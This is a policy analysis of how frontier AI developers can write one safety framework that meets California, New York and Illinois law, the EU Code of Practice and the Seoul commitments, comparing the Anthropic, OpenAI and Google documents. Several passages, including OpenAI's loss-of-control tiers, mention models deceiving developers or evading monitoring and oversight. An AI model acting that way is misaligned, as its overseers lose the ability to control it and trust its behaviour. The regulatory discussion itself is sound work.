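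The main argument against using the state definition's list is that it is fixed. If researchers discover a new kind of danger in 2027, the state definition does not require developers to look for it, while the EU Code requires a new search for risks with each new model. The list also leaves out known harms. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of the academic literature, found 13 categories of systemic risk, including harm to democracy and fundamental rights. However, the review did not assess how plausible each risk is, so it does not establish which of them belong in a framework.

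Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, its 2024 comments on the first draft of the code, argued that the chosen risk categories lacked a scientific consensus and would draw effort away from harms with better evidence behind them. The evidence for cyberattack risk, at least, has been much stronger since the break-in at Hugging Face.

A broad definition is also hard to apply consistently, because "significant impact" has no agreed measure. Two signatories with similar models could identify different further risks, or none. If a company considered its chatbot's effect on public mental health and found no systemic risk, it would have followed the process, and the AI Office would need its own evidence to show the conclusion was wrong.

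## What the document must contain, clause by clause

The three state laws list the same ten topics for a framework to describe, almost word for word. Most of these topics also appear in the EU Code and the Seoul commitments, so one table of contents can serve every regime. Under each heading, the state laws require a developer to describe its own approach, while the EU Code prescribes steps that the developer must carry out as well as describe.

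### The ten topics side by side

The table lists topics in the order of the California Legislature's text and matches each to the closest provisions in the EU Code's safety chapter and the Seoul text. The safety chapter has ten commitments, each divided into measures, and the Seoul text has eight paragraphs, numbered I to VIII.

| State topic | EU Code | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Using national and international standards and industry best practice | Commitment 1: a state-of-the-art framework | V: take account of best practice and international standards |
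| 2. Setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Commitment 4: measurable risk tiers and a rule for what is acceptable | II: thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples |
| 3. Applying mitigations based on those assessments | Commitments 1 and 5: safeguards for each tier, robust against attempts to defeat them | III: how the company will choose and apply safeguards |
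| 4. Reviewing assessments and mitigations when deciding on deployment or extensive internal use | Commitment 4: go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | IV: go ahead only if the remaining risk is below the threshold |
| 5. Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Commitments 1 and 3: outside evaluators, and an account of any other outside influence on decisions | I and VIII: consider outside evaluations and explain how outsiders take part |
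| 6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures | Commitments 1 and 7: an update process, and conditions for revising the report on a model | V and the opening text: keep safeguards under review and explain changes publicly |
| 7. Securing unreleased model weights | Commitment 6: a security goal and measures that meet it | III: robust security controls |
| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Commitment 9: track, investigate and report serious incidents | No direct equivalent |
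| 9. Internal governance to make sure the company follows its processes | Commitment 8: responsibilities assigned at every level | VI: roles, responsibilities and resources |
| 10. Managing risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight | Commitments 1 and 4 mention use, without a separate heading | I: assess risks throughout the model's life |

The framework can leave out some of the middle column. Under the EU Code, each model also gets its own Model Report, which goes to the AI Office and contains the test results, the detailed reasons for release and the full set of security measures. The framework needs only "a high-level description" of how the company assesses and reduces risk, plus specific items such as the risk tiers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, interprets that description as covering Commitments 2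 to 6. On that reading, a company could leave incident reporting out of its EU framework, but the state laws require the framework to cover incidents.

### "Approaches" or "handles"

California's law and the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill both require a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" the ten topics. The New York State Senate's text requires one that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" them.

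A developer can describe its approach to something by stating a general policy, but to describe in detail how it handles something, it has to set out what it actually does. On third parties, for example, a developer in California or Illinois could arguably just write that it invites outside experts to test its models where their knowledge adds to its own. In New York it would probably have to explain which risks those experts look at, at what stage, with what access to the model, and what happens when they disagree with the company's staff. This heading doesn't require a developer to hire outside testers, so one that never does could probably say so and still comply, though Illinois separately requires an audit.

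This wording explains why Morrison Foerster called the New York and California frameworks identical while METR read New York's as more demanding. New York requires the same topics but in more depth. How much more is uncertain, because the act takes effect only in January 2027 and no court has interpreted it. A developer that wants one text for all three states should write it to New York's standard, which will also satisfy the other two.

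Developers have a reason to stay vague, because every added detail is another promise that an attorney general can enforce. California's wording leaves them room to write in general terms, but New York's leaves much less. New York may require more detail than the EU Code on some topics, since the Code lets a company keep its framework fairly general and put the specifics in the Model Report.

### The steps in the EU Code

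The AI Act is vague about how providers should assess and mitigate systemic risks, as CSET points out, but the Code supplies a procedure. A signatory must complete this procedure before placing a model on the EU market. It must also approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market.

Once the signatory has identified the risks and written scenarios for them, it models each risk by working out how the AI model's abilities could lead to harm. For instance, a request for laboratory advice could lead to the release of a pathogen. The signatory then combines this analysis with test results and outside information to estimate the risk. Under the Code, the estimate can be numerical, such as a percentage range set against a range of damage in euros, or a plain rating such as "moderate" or "critical".

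Next, the signatory compares the model with its risk tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The framework must explain how the signatory uses the tiers to decide this and why that method keeps the risk acceptable. It must also outline the safeguards each tier requires. When the signatory repeats the assessment after adding safeguards, it can reuse any parts that are still valid.

The comparison must include a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests understated its abilities, or the safeguards fail. Suppose a tier begins when a model solves 60 per cent of a set of laboratory problems, and earlier models scored up to eight points higher after release, once users had found better ways to prompt them. The company might then treat 52 per cent as reaching the tier, so a model that scored 55 per cent would need the tier's stronger safeguards.

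For each risk with tiers, the company must also forecast in the framework when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached, and explain its assumptions. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. It is useful because some safeguards, especially security, take a long time to build, so a company that expects to cross a tier in nine months needs to start work on them now.

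Between full assessments, the signatory runs lighter tests at trigger points that the framework must list and justify. METR's template sets these points at every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), after each stage of later training, and before the company gives new teams access to the model or gives it new tools.

The document must state a security goal that names the attackers the company intends to stop. These must include non-state outside groups and company insiders. If the company expects foreign intelligence services to try to steal its weights, it must name them too.

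The Code divides responsibility for risk into four roles and describes an arrangement that counts as sufficient:

- A board committee or independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
- Executives who run risky parts of the business, such as the head of research, own the risks those parts create.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, and must not also run research or products.
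- An internal audit function or similar party checks whether the arrangements are adequate and reports to the board or another independent body.

The Code requires these steps but does not set an acceptable level of risk. METR notes in its template that the Code prescribes neither the example tiers nor the safeguards attached to them, so two companies could follow every step and still set different limits. However, the Code requires tiers and safeguards to be "appropriate" and the framework to be state of the art, so the AI Office can argue that a company has set a tier too high. A state attorney general has no comparable standard for the threshold itself and would have to show that the developer left out a topic, misled the public or broke its own framework.

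### Gaps in both directions

A developer that wrote its framework only to satisfy the three states' laws could leave out the safety margin, the forecast, the trigger points, the named attackers and the rule for acceptable risk. It could set a single threshold that its models had already passed, because the laws allow several tiers but don't require them, and it would not have to justify that threshold. It could also make its chief executive responsible for both releasing products and judging their risks, as long as the framework described this accurately.

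A framework written only for the EU would also leave gaps, the largest of which concerns internal use. The Code covers models that a signatory uses itself, and forbids using one whose risks are unacceptable. But the full assessment is normally due only before a market release or when something undermines the existing assessment. If a company used a model internally to write code for six months before releasing it, it might run only lighter tests, unless those tests gave cause for concern. The state laws require the framework to explain how the company reviews the risks when deciding to use a model "extensively internally", including the risk that the model gets around the people and systems supervising it.

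The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download the weights of a more capable one, presumably because a thief would gain little. The state requirement on weight security has no such exemption, so a company that uses the exemption in Europe must still describe in its state framework how it protects the weaker model's weights.

The remaining gaps are smaller:

- **Standards:** the Code allows signatories to rely on international standards, but does not require a section on which ones they use and how.
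- **Incident response:** the Code has detailed rules on tracking and reporting, while the state topic also covers the response. A state framework should explain, for instance, who can cut off a user or shut down a model.
- **Modified models:** a state framework has to say how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. The Code lists changes that require a new Model Report, such as further training or access to more tools. A company could use that list for both purposes, at the price of publishing more often in the United States.

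### The promise not to develop or deploy

In paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds. The state laws have no equivalent. They require a developer to describe how it reviews risks and safeguards as part of the decision to deploy, but the developer could describe a review that leaves the chief executive free to deploy the model whatever the review finds.

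Suppose a model crosses a company's biological threshold, and testers defeat every safeguard the company tries. Under the Seoul commitments, the company has promised to stop. Under the EU Code, it must not proceed either, and if the model is already on the market, it must restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary. The state laws allow the company to release the model unless its own framework forbids this. The company would have to publish a summary of the assessment and its results, and embarrassment might deter it from releasing the model.

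If a Seoul signatory publishes one framework worldwide, American states can enforce the voluntary promise in it. The company cannot leave the promise out of that framework, because the Seoul text requires signatories to set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold.

Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether the remaining risk is below them, which makes the promise weaker than it sounds. The UK government tried to limit this discretion in its text, under which companies should set thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, and in line with international agreements those governments have joined. The EU Code limits it further by requiring companies to include a safety margin and send their reasoning to the AI Office.

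### METR's template as a test

METR's template shows how far one document can cover both the EU Code and California's SB 53. METR wrote the first version in April 2025 from a draft of the Code, revised it in August to match the final text, and added California's requirements in November. The template is written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, and any company may copy it.

The template has eight parts:

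1. Risk assessment and mitigation
2. Safety and security mitigations
3. Standards for testing models
4. Monitoring after release
5. Reports on each model
6. Responsibility for risk
7. Transparency
8. Updates to the framework

Colours show whether a passage comes from the EU rules, SB 53 or neither, and footnotes quote the Californian provision a passage is meant to satisfy.

The text based on the EU Code already dealt with most of California's ten topics. METR's footnotes mark the sections on thresholds, mitigations, deployment decisions, updates, weight security and incidents as also answering SB 53, and the part on responsibility covers governance. To match the Californian law more closely, METR added:

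- a list of the standards and industry practices that the developer follows, including guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology;
- a review by internal and outside teams of the company's decision on whether a risk is acceptable;
- a section on internal use, with a report every three months to the AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services;
- a clause on responding to incidents, and a new category for models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring;
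- basic facts for the transparency report, such as release dates and supported languages.

The section on internal use is the most substantial addition. It covers stolen weights, misuse by employees, models that pursue unintended goals, and AI research that speeds up until the company can no longer supervise it. SB 53 does not specify what an assessment of internal use must contain, so METR devised an outline. The suggested evidence includes which staff can access unreleased models, what permissions those models have, and how much computing power goes to projects that are secret even within the company.

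The result is encouraging for a company that wants a single document, because the additions fit within the existing EU structure. But METR left some of the hardest parts blank, including the threshold for harmful manipulation and the dates and reasons in the forecasts. METR warns that the text may not fully comply with either regime, and does not consider it state of the art. The template also predates the final New York and Illinois laws. For example, some of its incident deadlines are as long as 15 days, while those states allow 72 hours.

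Some sentences written for the EU would also be risky to publish as a state framework. For example, "We will meet and exceed any future standards and best practices" reflects the Code's demand for a state-of-the-art framework. If that promise were enforceable in California, it would commit the company to standards that don't exist yet.

The template's second tier for cyberattacks has a similar problem. Before starting to develop a model in this tier, the company must reach security level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, a research institute, which means stopping theft by sophisticated state-backed attackers. Elsewhere in the template, METR acknowledges that nobody has yet developed the measures for that level. A company that copied this tier would therefore break its own framework as soon as it started developing such a model. A company can copy the template's structure with little risk, but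 its lawyers should check every sentence that begins "we will".

### A biological threshold for every regime

METR's threshold for chemical and biological weapons is a good starting point but would need changes. A model reaches it by giving non-experts guidance that significantly raises their chance of developing, acquiring or deploying a weapon that could cause more than 100 deaths. The state definition of catastrophic risk begins at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so a model that could help with an attack killing 70 people might fall below METR's threshold and still pose a catastrophic risk.

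METR also leaves out radiological weapons, because it expects few deaths from them, and nuclear weapons, because the materials are so hard to obtain. The state definition and the EU Code's mandatory risks include both. A radiological attack might kill few people and still cause over $1 billion in property damage by making a city centre unusable. A company could conclude that its model adds little to these risks, but only after assessing them.

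METR presumes that a model reaches the threshold if it performs about as well on biological tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, three models from 2025 whose developers took the precaution of treating them as possibly that dangerous. Under the EU Code, a company whose models have already reached this tier needs to define a higher one. METR suggests setting it at the point where a model lets experts match a leading state weapons programme.

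The clause below is a draft for an imaginary company, with invented figures. The left-hand column reads as one continuous text, and the right-hand column shows which regimes require each part.

| Text of the clause | Which regimes need it |
|---|---|
| Tier 1: without safeguards, the model substantially raises the chance that people with no specialist training could acquire, make or release a biological weapon. | All. "Make or release" matches the state definition, and "acquire" is for the EU Code. |
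| A model at this tier could give expert-level help with an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people in a single incident. | State laws, to link the threshold to catastrophic risk |
| A model reaches Tier 1 if it solves 60 per cent of our laboratory problems. Our biology team runs this test during training, before release and before extensive internal use. | All. The EU Code requires a measurable tier, the Seoul text a threshold that someone can check, and New York the detail. |
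| We treat a score of 52 per cent as reaching the tier, because earlier models scored up to eight points higher after release. | EU Code: safety margin |
| Before training a model that we expect to reach Tier 1, we secure its weights against criminal hackers and dishonest staff. | All. Only the EU Code requires the company to name the attackers. |
| Before release or extensive internal use, we train the model to refuse dangerous requests and filter its answers. Outside biologists then spend 500 hours trying to get past these safeguards. | All. "Extensive internal use" is for the state laws, and no regime requires the figure of 500 hours. |
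| We accept the remaining risk only if the biologists cannot obtain a working protocol and at least two separate safeguards stopped them. One safeguard may fail, but a novice is unlikely to defeat both. | EU Code: rule for acceptable risk, with reasons and a margin for failed safeguards |
| If we cannot meet this condition, we will not develop the model further, use it or release it. | EU Code and Seoul commitments |
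| If the model is already on the market, we will restrict or withdraw it. | EU Code |
| Tier 2: the model lets trained biologists match a leading state weapons programme. A model reaches it if specialists using it finish in a month a design task that takes similar teams a year. None of our models has reached it. We would give access only to laboratories that we had vetted. | EU Code: a tier not yet reached, with its safeguards |
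| We expect to reach Tier 2 between 2028 and 2030, if test scores keep rising at their present rate. | EU Code: forecast |
| We set Tier 1 after consulting government specialists, because a lack of expertise stops most people from making such weapons. An intolerable situation would be two students using the model to grow and release a contagious virus. | Seoul commitments: outside input, reasons and an example |

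A company writing only for the states would need to describe only the threshold, the test, the weight security and the safeguards. For California and Illinois, it could probably also replace the test score with a statement that its biology team judges whether a model could help a novice. That would be risky in New York, which requires the company to describe "in detail" how it assesses thresholds.

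US state attorneys general could try to enforce the lower score of 52 per cent and the promise not to release, even though only the EU Code or the Seoul commitments required the company to write these extra sentences. They could try this because the whole clause, unlike a threshold for election manipulation, concerns catastrophic risk as the states define it.

The company should therefore keep the figures that a regime needs and drop the rest. It has to keep the 60 per cent score, because the EU Code requires a measurable tier, but it can drop the 500 hours. If the biologists stopped after 480 hours because they had run out of ideas, the company would have broken its framework without making anyone less safe. It could instead promise that outside biologists will test the safeguards until they stop finding new weaknesses, and report the hours for each model separately.

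For the EU Code, the framework also needs a sentence on accidental releases. It needs clauses like this one for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, although the company can reuse much of the wording on safeguards and on the decision to proceed.

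## One global document, a document with annexes, or one for each jurisdiction

One clause on biological weapons can serve every regime, as the draft above shows, but the company still has to decide which document to put it in. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary safety policy and a separate document for legal compliance, while Google uses one framework for both.

### How each arrangement works

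A company with a single worldwide framework publishes it for the three states, sends it to the AI Office and uses it to meet the Seoul commitments. Each passage has to meet the most demanding requirements on its subject, so the biological test needs both the detail New York requires and the safety margin the EU requires. When a new law takes effect, the company adds whatever is missing, and the addition becomes part of the text for every regime.

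A company can instead keep a general policy in its own terms and add a compliance document, or an annex for each regime. The compliance document restates the parts that the law requires, uses the law's definitions and names the legal entity responsible. An annex can be very short if it refers back to the general policy. But if a California annex reads "section 3 of our policy describes how we test models", section 3 probably becomes part of the framework that California can enforce. A company that wants its policy to stay voluntary has to repeat the passage in the annex instead of referring to it.

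The third option is a self-contained document for each regime. In practice, two would be enough, because the three states use the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same list of ten topics. The company would write an American document to New York's standard and a European one to the EU Code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published such a set, although OpenAI has a separate text for the EU.

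### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic said the document would serve "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements" and its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

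Anthropic's compliance framework sorts models' capabilities into tiers for each risk and explains the safeguards, the protection of model weights and the response to incidents. The risks in the December announcement were cyberattacks, the four kinds of weapon in the state definition, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic's transparency hub also listed harmful manipulation. A framework has to cover that risk under the EU Code but not under any state law, so Anthropic is probably using the document in Europe too.

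The scaling policy has a different structure. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a table sets out four thresholds:

- A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons.
- A model replaces the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.
- AI systems have enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results.
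- AI systems automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI itself.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't. It does promise to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

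| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| First published | December 2025 | September 2023 |
| Purpose | Compliance with SB 53 and other rules | Anthropic's view of best practice |
| Risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control; manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research |
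| Meaning of "catastrophic risk" | Follows the legal definition | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence |
| Enforceable as a framework in California | Yes | Probably not |

The two documents are only loosely connected. In the scaling policy, Anthropic does not name the compliance framework but says that it will use "separate documents" where the law requires more than the policy covers, to keep the policy focused on its most central measures. In a footnote, it adds that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves definitions such as SB 53's to the compliance documents.

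That footnote also helps keep the policy from counting as a framework under the law, though perhaps not completely. California defines a framework by its content, as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the scaling policy contains such protocols. The risks it covers include an engineered pandemic that threatens civilisation, which would kill more than 50 people, the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The attorney general could therefore argue that the policy is part of Anthropic's framework. Anthropic would answer that it published a separate document to comply with the law and labelled the policy voluntary. Anthropic's argument seems stronger, but no court has considered it. Either way, SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to the policy.

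Anthropic's scaling policy and compliance framework began to diverge within ten weeks. Anthropic rewrote the scaling policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had removed nuclear and radiological risks and its references to cyber operations without explaining why. The compliance framework still covers all of these.

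Anthropic also dropped the implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. The old promise had a loophole, since a footnote let the company relax its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. But the change raises the question of which document, if either, now contains the similar promise from the Seoul commitments. Anthropic's transparency hub links those commitments to both the scaling policy and the compliance framework. The scaling policy now promises a delay only in certain situations, such as when Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors, so an unconditional promise would have to be in the compliance framework.

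### OpenAI's governance framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to severe risks, and that the new document applies relevant parts of that approach to specific legal duties.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has two legal functions. It is the company's frontier AI framework in California and, in the EU, the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that goes to the AI Office. OpenAI has three texts in all: the voluntary Preparedness Framework, the governance framework and the full Safety and Security Framework.

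The governance framework also makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance with SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for compliance with the EU Code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

OpenAI combined the two sets of definitions instead of keeping them apart. It uses "systemic risk" for both California's catastrophic risk and the EU's systemic risk. Its four risk categories are the EU Code's four mandatory ones, and it put California's list of crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft) under loss of control. Three of the categories have tiers:

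| Tier | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help comparable to public resources, or technical help with known methods | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Reliable on multi-step tasks but below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities | Gives novices meaningful help with known agents, compared with the tools of 2021 | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks and reliably evades detection in a variety of tests |
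| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or makes a biological agent without human help | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot reliably detect evasion |

The cyber tiers suit both regimes well. Tier 2 covers a model that greatly helps human attackers, as the EU Code requires, and Tier 3 covers attacks without human supervision, as the state definition requires.

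OpenAI worded the casualty threshold less carefully. It includes risks of "greater than 50 fatalities" but leaves out serious injuries, which California also counts. The omission may have little legal effect, because OpenAI says elsewhere that it means catastrophic risk as California defines it. But staff who used the figure as a working rule would set the threshold too high. Copying the statute's words would have avoided the problem.

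OpenAI's public text omits some content that the EU Code requires. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI calls an exploratory area that monitoring after release may address better than testing beforehand. It also has no forecast of when OpenAI's models will reach the next tier. Both may be in the document for the AI Office, but the public cannot check. The public text also has no tiers for nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI's reason is that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

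OpenAI makes a firmer promise about deployment than Anthropic does in its scaling policy. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI says it will not deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced the risk enough. This promise is in the document that California can enforce. It does not expressly cover further development, which the Seoul commitments also restrict.

OpenAI says it keeps the Preparedness Framework separate so that the document can advance the science of managing severe risks and follow the company's changing practices. The document may therefore define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds. But the separation is incomplete, because the governance framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who decides about deployment. California could argue that OpenAI has made that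 appendix part of its legal framework.

OpenAI's governance framework, as published in May, names neither New York nor Illinois. OpenAI describes it as meeting various frontier AI laws "including" California's and the EU's, so it could add the other two states without changing the structure. New York would probably require more detail. For example, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit" input from outside experts, and lists some forms this could take. The framework's coverage of internal use is also limited, since the process it describes applies to internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight.

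### Google and the other developers

Google has no compliance document separate from its safety framework. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the combined risks of automated AI research and misaligned models. Its sections on scope, governance and updates name no law, but some of the wording is close to the EU's. For instance, Google limits the framework to models with "high-impact capabilities", a term from the AI Act.

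Google's framework shows how much a single document can leave readers to work out. It defines frontier models as those that come near or exceed the abilities of Google's other models. A new model trained with 3 x 10^25 operations could be well behind Google's best and fall outside that definition, but the AI Act would still presume that it carries systemic risk. The framework also mentions incidents only briefly, as something Google learns from, while the state laws require Google to describe how it identifies and responds to them. Google may deal with both points in other documents, but the framework does not say where.

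For the remaining developers, lists by METR and the Future of Life Institute give the titles of the public frameworks and some of their dates, but do not show which laws each document names. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) gives the versions that Meta and xAI were using in November 2025. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that both companies have since published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, so those versions are out of date.

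| Developer | Public framework | Regimes named | Latest known revision | EU version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | One: Frontier Safety Framework | None in the main sections on scope and updates | April 2026 | Required; unclear whether it differs from the public text |
| Meta | At least one: Frontier AI Framework | Unclear | Version 1.1 in July 2025, then an update by July 2026 | Not required by the EU Code, which Meta has not signed |
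| Microsoft | At least one: Frontier Governance Framework | Unclear | Unclear | Required if it has a model with systemic risk; contents unclear |
| Amazon | At least one: Frontier Model Safety Framework | Unclear | Unclear | Required if it has a model with systemic risk; contents unclear |
| xAI | At least one: Risk Management Framework | Unclear | August 2025, then an update by July 2026 | Required if it has a model with systemic risk; contents unclear |
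| Mistral | None around December 2025 | None | None | Required if it has a model with systemic risk; contents unclear |

Microsoft's framework has the same title as OpenAI's, but METR already listed it in December 2025, five months before OpenAI published its own.

Mistral agreed to the Seoul commitments, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed it among the companies without a published framework around the end of 2025. It has also signed the EU Code, so it may have a framework that it has shown only to the AI Office.

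### One text or several

The strongest practical argument for a single document is that staff know which rules apply. Suppose an Anthropic employee is deciding whether a new model needs tests for radiological weapons. The scaling policy no longer mentions them, but the compliance framework covers them, so the employee has to know that both documents exist and that the legal one takes precedence. Anthropic can solve this with an internal procedure that combines the two, but then it has to keep a third document up to date.

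A single text is also easier for outsiders to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Anyone repeating the evaluation would have to decide which of Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents to score. Someone who read only Anthropic's scaling policy would conclude that the company had stopped managing cyber risk under any framework, and someone who read only its compliance framework would miss the regular risk reports.

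*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI staff member, says that Anthropic and OpenAI did not need separate frameworks and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep a single one. It also criticises Google's new governance section, which states that the company has assigned responsibilities without identifying who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Another criticism is that Google says it may involve outsiders "as needed" without explaining when.

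The main argument for separate texts is that a single document can turn a broken voluntary promise into a legal breach. In its first year under its scaling policy, Anthropic finished one round of model tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It disclosed this in October 2024, along with other lapses such as leaving out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and then extended the interval to six months. If that deadline had been in a framework under SB 53, Anthropic would have been admitting a breach that the state could penalise. A company in that position has good reason to promise less, or to stop reporting small failures.

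Legal liability could also distort the tests. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the scaling policy, as saying that its old commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold meant expensive safeguards or a pause. The prospect of a fine for missing one of those safeguards would add to that pressure. The article instead concludes from his account that companies should not write their own rules and then judge whether they have kept them.

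However, voluntary promises are easier to withdraw. When Anthropic introduced its compliance framework, it praised SB 53 because the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later it dropped the promise to pause from its voluntary policy. It did so openly and published its reasons, and Williams and Freund came to think this was better than keeping a promise the company would not honour. Still, SB 53 could not hold Anthropic to a promise that was only in the voluntary policy.

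OpenAI's compliance document has many sentences about what the company "may" do, even though a separate document written only to meet the law should be more precise. Fear of enforcement can't fully explain such language, because Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" in most of the frameworks they scored, when none of the state laws had yet taken effect. They concluded that the frameworks were better at helping companies improve their own practice than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

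That finding gives some support for having two documents with different purposes. Anthropic issued five versions of its scaling policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and one of the changes defined its threshold for automated research more clearly. A company learns from such revisions, but a regulator needs a text that stays unchanged long enough to compare with what the company did. A voluntary policy is therefore best suited to material that no law requires and that the company expects to change often, such as research goals and proposals for the industry.

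There is much less reason to split thresholds, tests and safeguards across documents, because the same staff run the same tests whichever law applies. A company could put these in one enforceable document and add short annexes for local definitions, responsible entities and filing duties. Its voluntary policy could then refer to that document for the tests instead of describing them again. This doesn't make the voluntary policy part of the legal framework, whereas a reference in the opposite direction, such as OpenAI's to its Preparedness Framework, might. Anthropic could also have avoided two separate lists of risks this way, with its scaling policy referring to the full list in the compliance framework and explaining which risks the company considers gravest.

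## What is published and what only regulators see

A developer that keeps its thresholds, tests and safeguards in one enforceable document still needs different versions for different readers. The three state laws require the developer to publish its framework but let it redact some passages. The EU Code requires the developer to give the AI Office the full text, and to publish a summary only in some cases. Freshfields notes that the EU focuses on submissions to regulators, and California on public documents.

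None of the three laws requires a developer to send state officials its unredacted framework, so those officials normally see only what the public sees.

| Document | The public | EU AI Office | State agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | State laws: full text with redactions. EU Code: a summary, if necessary | Full text | Published version |
| Report on a new model | State laws: transparency report. EU Code: a summary, if necessary | Full Model Report | Published version |
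| Summary of risks from internal use | Nothing | No separate report, but the Model Report covers how the company uses the model | Every three months, or on another schedule |
| Detailed technical records | Nothing | On request | No routine access |

The auditors that Illinois requires from 2028 will also see the unredacted versions of published documents.

### Redactions under the state laws

California lets a developer redact a published document only where necessary to comply with federal or state law, or to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. New York and Illinois have the same list, which does not include embarrassment or fear of a lawsuit. Commercial sensitivity justifies redaction only if the information is a trade secret, which roughly means that it is valuable because competitors don't know it and the company takes care to keep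 it secret.

The published version must describe what kind of information the developer removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years. The laws don't specify when the five years begin, so it is safest to count from the last day the redacted version was online.

No official approves redactions in advance, but a developer that removes too much risks a penalty because the Illinois bill, like the other two laws, penalises failure to publish a "compliant document".

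The same rules apply to transparency reports. Morrison Foerster considers California's and New York's reports identical, so one text should do for both. Illinois also requires large developers to provide their risk assessment summaries in a machine-readable format, to help others verify claims about models. The Illinois General Assembly's final text doesn't define "machine-readable". It lets developers put the summaries in a system card but doesn't clearly exempt them from the format rule, so a cautious developer would also publish a structured data file. The format duty probably starts on 1 January 2027, because Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists only the framework and audit duties as starting a year later.

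### What the AI Office receives

Signatories of the EU Code must give the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of approving it, and do the same for each update. The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market.

Suppose a company plans to release a model in the EU and the United States on Monday 1 March 2027. It must approve its framework by 15 February and give the AI Office the full text by 22 February. The Model Report is due on 1 March. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the report up to 15 business days late, by 22 March, but it must still send an interim version without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The state laws allow no such delay for the transparency report, so the American public could read a summary of the test results three weeks before the AI Office receives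 the full results.

The Model Report contains far more than a transparency report. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, it includes:

- the system prompt, which is the set of instructions the model receives before a user starts typing;
- all test results that matter for systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test;
- the limitations of the safeguards;
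- an outline of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

A company can redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it. The Code does not allow this exception for the framework. The company must also keep more detailed records, such as a full description of the model's architecture, for at least ten years after release and give them to the AI Office on request. The AI Office must handle what it receives under the confidentiality rule in Article 78 of the AI Act.

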